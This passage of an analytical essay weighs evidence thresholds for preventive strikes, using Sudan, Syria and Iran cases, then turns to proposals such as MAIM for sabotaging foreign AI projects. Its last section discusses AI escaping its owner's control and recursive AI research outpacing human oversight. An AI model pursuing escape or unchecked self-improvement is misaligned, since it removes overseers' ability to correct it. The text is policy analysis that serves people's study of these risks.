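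One answer is that the state has already done something wrong. Conspirators commit a crime before they hurt anyone, and a ruler who secretly builds a weapon to threaten his neighbors exposes them to a terrible risk. This answer applies only if the ruler really is building the weapon, so it doesn't cover the four cases in ten in which he isn't.

David Luban reaches a more permissive conclusion in *Preventive War* (2004). He rejects a general right to preventive war because almost any rivalry between two armed states would qualify, which would make wars far too common. But he makes an exception for a rogue state, which combines militarism, a violent record and a hostile ideology with growing military power. He argues that an attack by such a state need not be imminent to justify preventive war if it is highly probable. His exception rightly treats past conduct as evidence of what a government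 will do, but leaders who want a war will conclude that their enemy fits the description.

Defenders of a mistaken strike often reply that people can only act on the evidence they have. Suppose a man who has threatened to kill a police officer starts pulling something dark from his coat, and the officer shoots him. The object turns out to be a phone. Most people would not call the officer a murderer if he had every reason to expect a gun. George Brandis, Australia's attorney general, applied the same idea to states when he said they must judge a threat on "all available evidence when the assessment is made".

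The reply is right about blame, and it fits the threshold formula, in which p depends on what the government knows. But the man the officer killed was still not an attacker, and his family has lost as much as if the officer had been careless. Governments also have more control over their evidence than an officer with half a second to decide. If they ignored dissenting analysts or sent the inspectors home, they can't use misleading evidence as an excuse.

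A person can act rightly and still owe something to the people they harm. In 1905 a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and it battered the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), the state's highest court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

### Making the attacker pay

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed that a state wanting to use preventive force should present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial investigation afterward. If the investigators found that the threat had not been real, the attackers would face penalties such as compensating the victims. If they found that the attackers had been right, the states that had opposed the action would have to help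 pay for it. A state that failed to persuade the Council could turn to a coalition of democracies, under the same conditions.

In the standard example, a strike costs the attacker 20 and is sure to prevent a loss of 100. A payment due only after a false alarm raises the threshold as follows.

| Payment after a false alarm | Attacker's threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 30 | 38% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 220 | 75% |

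If the strike does harm worth 30 to people in the target country, making the attacker pay for that harm almost doubles the threshold. A payment of 60 raises the threshold to the preponderance standard without requiring a judge to approve the strike. Reaching O'Connell's standard takes a payment of 220, more than twice the harm the weapon would have done.

The attacker also has to expect to pay the 60. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that anyone will collect, its threshold is 30 percent instead of 50. The permanent members of the Security Council are among the states most able to launch such strikes and the hardest to collect from. The best inducement Buchanan and Keohane offer is that approval brings allies, money and bases, which even a superpower may want badly enough to sign.

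Penalties would also change how the suspected state behaves. In the Debs-Monteiro game, with a 60 percent chance of detection, raising the threshold from 20 to 38 percent would reduce mistaken attacks from 46 to 29 in every 100 disputes. But the target would arm in 61 of every 100 disputes instead of 38, because it would know that its enemy needed better evidence to attack.

Charging Council members that oppose action is meant to correct the opposite error, failing to act against a real program. At present, a member can block action and leave other countries facing a nuclear threat. But a member that votes no when the evidence suggests a 30 percent chance of a program has not acted foolishly, even if the program turns out to exist. Likewise, an attacker that acts on an 80 percent chance may be unlucky. The payments are therefore easier to defend as a kind of insurance than as punishment.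 To assign blame, investigators would have to examine separately what each government knew.

They would also have to decide what to do about a target that had shut out inspectors or bluffed. A court might reduce the compensation of someone who helped cause his own injury, and the same rule here would discourage bluffing without treating secrecy as proof of a weapon. The reduction should apply to the government's claim for its buildings but not to claims by the families of people killed in them, because the families did not refuse anyone entry.

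## How past mistakes move the threshold: Sudan, Syria and Iran

Politicians and journalists seldom separate what a government knew from how its decision turned out. After a failure, they blame the intelligence agencies. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that this blame pushes the agencies toward the opposite mistake.

Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which an agency under attack for a miss lowers its threshold for sounding a warning. The resulting false alarms damage its reputation, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. They call this the "beta-shift cycle", after beta, the signal detection theory term for how readily a judge says yes. The cycle does not improve the agency's ability to tell a real program from an innocent one.

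Swinging between a high and a low cutoff also adds errors. If an agency has the poorest evidence in the earlier table (a d′ of 1) and half of the suspected states have a program, it gets 31 percent of cases wrong with the middle cutoff. With either the high or the low cutoff it gets 38 percent wrong, so an agency that alternates between them makes almost a quarter more errors than one that stays in the middle.

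Tetlock and Mellers write about the analyst's threshold for issuing a warning, while p* is the decision maker's threshold for acting. Blame can move both. A government can reasonably change p* if a disaster has shown that a miss is worse than it had thought, or if a false alarm has shown the same about needless attacks, but not merely because the last error is the easiest to remember.

### Misses and false alarms from 1991 to 2003

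The US agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Robb-Silberman commission, analysts shaken by that error were determined not to repeat it, and the September 11 attacks strengthened their determination. In October 2002 the agencies reported Iraqi programs that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers note that critics faulted the agencies for missing connections between pieces of evidence before September 11 and for drawing too many in Iraq.

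The order of events fits the theory, but three errors are a small sample, and the first two were both misses. The September 11 attacks also had little to do with the analysts who studied centrifuges. The Iraq estimate was wrong partly because the evidence was bad, and bad evidence can produce a false alarm at any threshold. Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are, so nobody can measure how much of a given failure came from a shifted threshold.

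Both of them later took part in an experiment that complicates the argument. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months, and found long-term benefits from holding people responsible for outcomes. But forecasters in a tournament learn the answers to many questions, while analysts of secret weapons programs may learn only one in a decade and be harshly attacked if they got it wrong.

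Tetlock and Mellers propose that analysts give numerical probabilities and that agencies score them over many judgments. Elected officials could then decide openly how much weight to give misses and false alarms. An official who could not tolerate even a 1 percent chance of a miss, as Suskind reported of Cheney, could defend that position in public without pressing analysts for higher estimates. Tetlock and Mellers expect politicians to resist because none of them wants to admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radiological bomb, even though zero tolerance for misses, taken literally, would mean accepting any number of false alarms.

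### Sudan, 1998

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. The Independent quoted an American official who claimed "high confidence" that the plant made a chemical used only to produce the nerve gas VX. He added that Sudanese soldiers patrolled the perimeter and that the United States had seen no commercial products from the plant.

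The physical evidence was one soil sample, collected by an agent, that tested positive for the chemical EMPTA. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that the agent had supposedly taken the sample two months before the attack, that the laboratory had tested it a month later, and that officials offered little other information. The United States also cited intercepted communications. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months earlier. INR, the State Department bureau that would dissent on Iraq four years later, also strongly doubted the evidence.

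For the soil sample to justify the target, officials had to be right that the test was accurate, that the EMPTA came from the plant, that the plant made it and did not just store it, and that al-Qaeda stood to benefit. An official who was 85 percent confident of each claim, given the ones before it, should have been only 52 percent confident that all four were true.

That could have been enough, because the attack killed one person and injured others, while nerve gas in al-Qaeda's hands might have killed thousands. Suppose the strike itself caused a loss of 2, an unstopped chemical program would cause a loss of 100, and destroying one plant had a 30 percent chance of stopping it. If hitting an innocent plant caused an additional loss of 10, the threshold would be 30 percent. But al-Shifa was a major source of medicine in a poor country, and a mistake would make the next American accusation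 harder to believe. If those harms raised the additional loss to 40, the threshold would be 60 percent.

The official had believed that the plant belonged to Sudan's military industry, but journalists who arrived within hours learned that it did not. The United States rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation and, according to Human Rights Watch, would not let an independent laboratory analyze the sample. A government that has already attacked has little to gain from such a test, which could humiliate it and at best would confirm what it has already claimed. But the refusal also kept US analysts from learning what the test would have shown.

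The best evidence for the strike came in 2001, when Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, testified in a New York court. The New York Review of Books called his testimony partial but striking corroboration that al-Qaeda had been involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. The testimony makes the fear behind the strike more reasonable, but it does not show that al-Shifa was the site. Because a factory cannot move, the United States could have sent its agent back for a second sample, but officials who had just lost two embassies did not want to wait.

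The 9/11 Commission concluded that doubts about the al-Shifa evidence, among other things, probably affected later decisions about using force against bin Laden. Samuel Berger, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, told the commission that they had not constrained him. If the commission was right, al-Shifa is the clearest example of the cycle, because a strike based on doubtful evidence made the government slower to act before a much larger failure, the September 11 attacks.

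### Syria, 2007

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, head of the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, brought CIA Director Michael Hayden photographs of a building in the Syrian desert. The CIA agreed that it was a nuclear reactor. Hayden then gave President Bush a separate level of confidence for each claim, according to a participant's account in Arms Control Wonk (2011).

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
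| The building is a reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on a reactor program for ten years | High |
| North Korea built this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor is part of a weapons program | Low |

Hayden, quoted in The Algemeiner's *New Details of 2007 Syria Operation May Provide Insight into Iran Attack*, said the CIA could not find other parts of a weapons program, such as a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel or active work on a warhead. He recalled in Ynet's *Ex-CIA director* that he still believed the reactor was part of a weapons program because he could think of no other use for the building. American officials said in 2008 that it was not equipped to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research.

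Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb the reactor. According to Bush's memoir, as summarized in TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'*, he thought bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback", and a covert team might not get in and out undetected. He told Olmert he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say" that Syria had a weapons program. Only Vice President Cheney favored an American strike at a meeting on June 17, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Assad has no atomic bomb*. Bush proposed taking the matter to the UN.

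In The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, Olmert tells Bush that the missing weapons team might be hidden inside Syria's secretive Scientific Studies and Research Center, and that the reactor was dangerous even if nobody could prove it. When Bush still refused, Olmert replied that Israel would act, according to The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on September 6.

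The two leaders had the same photographs and mostly the same analysis, so their disagreement was mainly about the threshold. Syria borders Israel, and an Israeli government could expect to lose far more from a Syrian bomb than the United States could. Israel also had less time, because bombing the reactor after it started could spread radioactive material. CIA analysts feared that a strike would start an all-out war between Israel and Syria. But Israel kept quiet about the attack, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid retaliating.

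After Iraq, a false alarm would have been more harmful to the United States. A second attack on an Arab country over weapons that nobody could find afterward would have done more damage than the first. Bush's demand for a public finding therefore made sense even if Hayden privately thought a weapons program very likely. Under the formula, greater harm from a false alarm raises p*, so the higher threshold need not reflect an irrational fear of repeating a mistake.

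American officials also had reason to expect that Israel, under Olmert, would act if they did not, so Bush could be more cautious. In the standard example, a strike causes a loss of 20 and is sure to prevent a loss of 100, so the threshold is 20 percent. If there is a 70 percent chance that an ally will destroy the target without any loss to you, your own strike prevents an expected loss of only 30, and your threshold rises to 67 percent.

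The missing extraction plant also weakened the argument for haste. Syria needed one to make a bomb from the reactor's fuel, so there was some time for diplomacy even if Assad had decided to build a bomb. The argument for Olmert's strike is that exposing the reactor would have let Syria defend the site or start the reactor, making a later strike much more dangerous. The Islamic State later seized the surrounding region, and most people are glad it found no reactor there, but that is hindsight because nobody in 2007 could have considered such a seizure likely.

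### The Iran estimate of 2007

Three months after the strike, US agencies concluded with "high confidence" in a new National Intelligence Estimate that Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 2003. Bush had wanted to keep the threat of force available, and The Jerusalem Post's *Abbas was ready to back Olmert deal, Bush memoir says* describes his outrage that his own agencies had undercut it. In the memoir he wondered whether they had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat the Iraq mistake.

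The president's remark matches Tetlock and Mellers's theory, but a less alarming estimate after a false alarm does not necessarily understate the threat. The agencies still gave the 2003 date in 2025, after many more years of watching Iran.

In 2008, Barack Obama's campaign drew a similar lesson from Iraq. In a statement that Waxman quotes, it wrote that preventive force may sometimes be necessary "but rarely", because Iraq had shown that threats are often less real than they seem.

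### Iran in June 2025

The US agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but they were much more concerned about its uranium. The table gives the estimates in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) for uranium in gas form, which centrifuges can enrich further.

| Enrichment | Stock on June 13, 2025 | Change since mid-May |
|---|---|---|
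| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | +169.7 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | +515.6 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | −90.4 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | +32.3 kg |

Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said the 60 percent material was enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. At the rate in the table, Iran was adding about one bomb's worth every five weeks.

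On June 9, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave his board another reason for suspicion when he reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The IAEA (2025) could not tell whether the material was still outside its supervision. Iran dismissed the findings as political and, in a statement reported by Fortune (2025), cited its leader's religious decree against nuclear weapons.

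On June 12 Iran told the IAEA it intended to open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22, and the attacks ended on June 24.

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the attack partly by Iran's intent, claiming that it had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into a weapon. He also claimed that Iran could have a bomb within a year, or even a few months. When reporters reminded President Donald Trump of the March judgment, he replied that his intelligence agencies were wrong. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish assembling one. Her statement was consistent with the March judgment, which was about whether Iran had made that decision.

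### From a decision to build to the time needed

If the agencies were right in March, Iran had no weapons program in June, and the strikes were a false alarm as defined here. Officials who supported the strikes would answer that the target was Iran's means of building a bomb, so it did not matter whether anyone had ordered one. That is a different trigger from the one Bush used in 2007.

It can be a reasonable one. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a state will decide to build a weapon over the next several years. A strike would cause a loss of 20 and prevent a loss of 100. If the government waits and detects the decision in time, it can strike then. Let u be the chance that it detects the decision too late. Waiting then has an expected loss of

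0.4 × [100u + 20(1 − u)] = 8 + 32u.

Striking now is better if u is above about 38 percent. If a state needs two years to build a bomb under constant inspection, u might be 10 percent, and the government should wait. If the state already has a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium and needs only a few weeks in a hidden workshop, u might be 60 percent, and the government should strike, even though the state is equally likely to ever decide to build a bomb in both cases.

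The best argument for the June attack is therefore that a government that waited for proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon might have received it too late to act. Iran had been shortening the remaining work every month, and it had hidden nuclear activities before.

However, inspectors were still visiting the plants, including Fordow, the deeply buried enrichment plant, on June 10 and the pilot plant at Natanz on June 11. The US agencies estimated that the attack added only some months to the time Iran would need to build a weapon. It also ended the inspections, so the IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the amount and location of nuclear material. Destroying centrifuges lowered u in the formula, but driving out the inspectors raised it, because they were the people most likely to notice a rush to build a bomb.

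Israel's agencies had missed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, and blame for that failure may also have helped lower Israel's threshold. But by 2025 Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses and crippled its ally Hezbollah, which made a strike less dangerous and more likely to succeed. Under the formula, those changes alone would lower the threshold, so the timing is weak evidence that blame played a part.

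### The war that began in February 2026

For eight months after the June strikes, Iran let inspectors into nearly all of the sites that had not been bombed, but none of those that had. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated February 27, Iran maintained that continuing threats made normal inspections impossible, and Grossi answered that Iran could not make its legal obligations conditional on an end to the threats.

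Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not confirm its purpose without going inside. Iran might have been recovering its uranium for a bomb or protecting it from the next attack. Grossi attended talks between American and Iranian negotiators on February 17 and 26, and technical talks were due in Vienna in the week of March 2.

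The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. The next day the White House described an "imminent nuclear threat", according to The National's *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible'* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Gabbard testified in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability, though she told the House that it still intended to. CIA Director John Ratcliffe called Iran an "immediate threat", according to ABC News (2026), but his examples included a buildup of missiles.

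The official legal justification relied even less on a claim that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz described the attack as the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way. He cited Iran's conduct since 1979, its attacks through allied militias, and the safety of shipping and American troops. He argued that Iran was building missiles to shield its efforts to restore its nuclear program, but he did not claim that Iran had ordered a weapon built or say when it could have one.

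Supporters of the war offer two legal arguments. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) calls the attack preemptive self-defense against an imminent threat, which requires evidence that the threat was imminent. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) dates the armed conflict between Israel and Iran to at least 2024, when Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel. If that conflict had not ended, Israel did not need to prove anything about a bomb. This argument is stronger when evidence of weapons intent is weak, but it depends on treating long pauses as part of one war, and it could equally justify an Iranian attack during a pause.

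Critics reject both. The Arms Control Association's *Illegal U.S.-Israel Attacks Not Justifiable on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026) denies that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, said the attack met none of the criteria for self-defense, according to L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran*. Waltz wrote that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures, but talks were due in Vienna two days after the attack began. He blamed Iran for refusing to negotiate in good faith, and a state can use talks to gain time. But US agencies had by then found no rebuilding that would have made waiting a few more weeks dangerous.

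The strongest case for the 2026 attack starts from Iran's refusal to account for its uranium. Iran had enough for several bombs, nobody outside the country could verify where it was, and the earlier strikes had given Iran more reason to want a weapon. The case against the attack rests on the same uncertainty, because bombing was unlikely to reveal where the uranium was.

The months since have supported the critics on that point. By June the IAEA could not report the size, location or chemical form of Iran's stock (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026). In September the agency reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to International Business Times' *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces* (2026). In early November the United States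 was offering up to $20 million for information about a program that Trump had repeatedly claimed to have obliterated (Scripps News, *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program*, 2026).

The IAEA told its members in a confidential report on November 13 that it still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By then, Trump was saying that no nuclear deal was needed, and Iranian officials were rejecting proposals to send the uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

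### Comparing the decisions

| | Sudan, 1998 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | One soil sample and intercepts | Photographs of a reactor | 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and undeclared sites | Missing uranium, activity at the tunnels, no access to bombed sites |
| US analysts' judgment | High confidence that the plant made EMPTA, with dissent from INR | High confidence in the reactor, low confidence in a weapons program | Iran was not building a weapon | No rebuilding of enrichment, but an intention to rebuild |
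| Action considered | Missile strike | Air strike, covert raid or diplomacy | Air strikes or more inspections and talks | Large-scale war or more talks |
| Cost of a false alarm | Deaths, lost medicine, lost credibility | A war with Syria and a second Iraq | Deaths, an end to inspections, a stronger motive to build | Deaths, regional war, even less knowledge of the uranium |
| Cost of a miss | Nerve gas in al-Qaeda's hands | A Syrian bomb, or a running reactor too dangerous to strike | An Iranian bomb built with little warning | The same, from hidden material |
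| Decision | The US struck | The US refused and Israel struck | Israel and the US struck | Israel and the US struck |

Between 2007 and 2026, the American trigger for action moved from evidence of a weapons program toward capability, time and past conduct. Israel's trigger moved much less, because Israel had already struck Osirak in 1981 and the Syrian reactor in 2007 before either could produce material for a bomb. The American change was therefore partly a move to the Israeli standard. It was also incomplete. Netanyahu still claimed Iran was working on a weapon and the White House still used the word "imminent", presumably because both thought capability alone would not persuade the public.

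These cases cannot show how far blame moves a threshold, because they differ in the president, the enemy, the weapon and the likely consequences of war, and because a strike attracts far more study than a suspicion that a government quietly dropped. They do disprove the rule that the memory of Iraq always holds an American president back, since Trump attacked Iran against the judgment of agencies that had learned caution from Iraq. The most informative comparison is between Bush and Olmert in 2007, because they looked at the same building in the same summer. A different estimate of a strike's consequences might have led them to agree, but better photographs probably would not have.

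## Proposals to deter or sabotage foreign AI projects

Bush and Olmert agreed that they were looking at a reactor, but a government looking at a foreign data center may not be able to tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training an AI powerful enough to threaten other countries. Several authors have nevertheless proposed that states threaten foreign AI projects with sabotage, or bomb them if nothing else works.

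The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their main concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

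1. If one state alone controlled a superintelligence, it would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. If that state lost control of the superintelligence, their survival would also be in danger.
3. Rivals can disrupt such a project before it succeeds.
4. The threat of disruption will therefore deter states from attempting one.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it, and that governments should try to make the resulting standoff more stable.

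#### Sole control

A state with superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and perhaps find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. A promise to use the AI peacefully would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort in one from the United States.

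The political scientist James Fearon disputes this step in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a far more advanced state could not safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons, because the attacker could never fully test a plan to destroy them all at once, and the defender could use decoys or keep its command systems off any network. If sabotage causes a loss of 20 and is sure to prevent a loss of 1,000, the threshold for sabotage is 2 percent. If Fearon is right and the loss prevented is only 100, the threshold rises to 20 percent. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, notes in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief in a coming superweapon could still start a war.

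#### Loss of control

An AI that escaped its owner's control could harm everyone, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to worry about its AI projects. A government that accepts this argument doesn't need evidence of hostile intent, but it does have to judge what a project is doing and how likely it is to go wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the government's own projects. If it sabotages foreign research because it says the work is too dangerous for anyone, but does the same research at home, its real motive is probably fear of losing the race.

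#### Disruption and deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI projects are vulnerable because they depend on huge, expensive data centers, poorly protected information and fragile supply chains. Others doubt that sabotage would hold back a determined state for long.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state, even if sabotage works. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A state threatened with sabotage may therefore as well try. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a state and costs 10. With an 80 percent chance of sabotage, the project still yields a net 10 on average, and it stops being worthwhile only when the chance reaches 90 percent. Punishing the sabotaged state by a further 50 would lower that threshold to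 60 percent, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

They answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that keeps going, because the state has to spend heavily on protection. In the example, if the project's cost rises from 10 to 30, a 70 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. But the protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so the threat could raise a project's cost without stopping it.

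In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds a step to the list above: the state under attack has to back down. Delaney uses the example of an American project facing a Chinese threat.

| Step | Delaney's probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
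| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That outcome need not be a world war, but it is what MAIM is supposed to prevent. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and he considers the steps only "largely independent".

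### What would trigger each step of the ladder

The escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers. Each response has its own evidence threshold, as do responses to suspected weapons programs. The table shows one way to set these thresholds. Its figures are invented, including the loss of 1,000 from an unstopped project.

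| Response | Possible trigger | Cost (C) | Chance of success (s) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Any advanced AI project | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Covert sabotage | Signs of preparation for fully automated AI research, and a refusal to discuss it | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Open cyberattack | Automated research under way | 90 | 30% | 30% |
| Physical attack | Automated research continuing in a protected site after warnings | 480 | 60% | 80% |

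Espionage needs hardly any evidence to justify it. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. A physical attack on a nuclear power requires strong evidence because it could lead to a war far more destructive than the attack itself.

Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM should build data centers in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. Because attacks would then be less harmful and risky, governments would require less evidence before launching one, so attacks might become less deadly but more often mistaken. Mueller describes the opposite tactic, in which a state could put its data centers near civilians to make escalation after an attack seem more likely.

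Hendrycks and Khoja make two claims about the lower steps that are hard to reconcile. They say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and that a country can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An engineer who sees a training run fail may blame a software bug, and a government that does suspect sabotage may not know which country did it or why. Secret sabotage can make rivals nervous about their projects, but it is a poor way to tell them what to stop doing.

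### Destabilizing projects and red lines

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter "destabilizing" AI projects, those that could upset the balance of power. They also describe the target as an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". A project's effect on the balance of power depends on its capabilities, but whether it is an aggressive bid depends on its owner's intent.

Even a specific capability may not be enough to trigger MAIM. In an interview with Lawfare, Kevin Frazier suggested that superhuman skill in cyberattacks or in creating biological weapons would be enough, but Hendrycks replied, "It would depend."

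#### Intelligence recursion

The proposal's clearest red line is intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research that builds ever stronger AI. They distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI by themselves.

Recursion makes a better red line than a bid for dominance because it is an activity, so a government could object to it without knowing what its rival intended. It is also the most plausible route to both dangers in the argument, since it could turn a small lead into a huge one and would leave people with little oversight of the result.

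A threshold of "fully" automated research could miss dangerous projects. If AIs do 99 percent of the research and a few people approve each step, the project may be nearly as dangerous without crossing the line. Delaney warns that a state could expand its project so gradually that no single change would prompt a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research. Automation might therefore show only that a company wanted to beat its competitors.

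Recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, may come too late to serve as a trigger for a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. The timing greatly affects how much evidence a government should demand, because the less time it has left to act, the lower its threshold for striking now.

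These proposals assume that a rival could tell that recursive self-improvement had begun. Modern War Institute, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) all doubt this.

#### The defense of ambiguity

Critics say MAIM cannot work without precise red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without them. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja say a threat to sabotage "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to influence anyone.

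Mueller agrees that ambiguity has advantages. An exact red line makes a threat more believable, but it also lets an opponent safely go right up to the line.

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. States can easily stay far from the line on power grids because their normal activities don't involve destroying them, but AI companies approach the recursion line simply by making their researchers more productive. An attack on a power grid is also visible once it has happened, while MAIM requires a government to act before any harm occurs. Courts eventually decide what "reasonable" means in a given case, but under MAIM the government that feels threatened would decide what counts as crossing the line, and it could move an ambiguous line to fit an attack it already wanted to make.

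#### Inferring intent from protection

Hendrycks and Khoja return to intent at the top of the escalation ladder. They say that if a rival protects its project against sabotage and rejects both transparency and negotiation, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions".

Heavy protection of an AI project is an ambiguous sign that a state seeks dominance, because a state with no such plan also wants to keep out thieves and saboteurs. Threats of sabotage make the sign weaker by leading more of these other states to protect their projects. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is bidding for dominance, and that 80 percent of states making such a bid would heavily protect their projects. If only 20 percent of other states would do so, seeing heavy protection raises the probability of a bid to 63 percent. If threats of sabotage lead 60 percent of other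 states to do so, the probability rises to only 36 percent. A refusal to negotiate adds some evidence, but Saddam Hussein's refusals to allow inspections show that a state can have other reasons for secrecy.

### Transparency and inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes checking the location of AI chips and using AI to help inspect data centers, in the hope that states will come to rely less on spying and more on verification. An AI inspector could examine the code running at a site and report only whether the work was destabilizing, so that no human inspector would learn any secrets.

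Secrecy is a serious obstacle to ordinary inspections. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are almost indistinguishable, and that inspections close enough to tell them apart could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to set common standards, such as distinct hardware for military AI. Such standards would make weapons easier to recognize but would not reveal recursion in a civilian laboratory.

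An AI inspector would also need a definition of "destabilizing". If a state had deliberately left its red line vague, the inspector could not report whether anybody had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to allow more precise red lines, and they argue that fear of sabotage will give states a reason to accept it. That fear could also lead states to reject verification, since they may not want to show a potential attacker where their chips are.

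### Treaties that allow force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a much broader prohibition in a *Time* article in March 2023. He wanted to shut down all the large computer clusters used to train AI, limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every suitable chip sold, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

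Yudkowsky's rule has an observable trigger, the building of a large cluster, and applies whatever the owner's purpose. He expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so he saw no need to distinguish peaceful projects from aggressive ones. MAIM would threaten only projects that seem to be heading for dominance and would leave most AI development alone.

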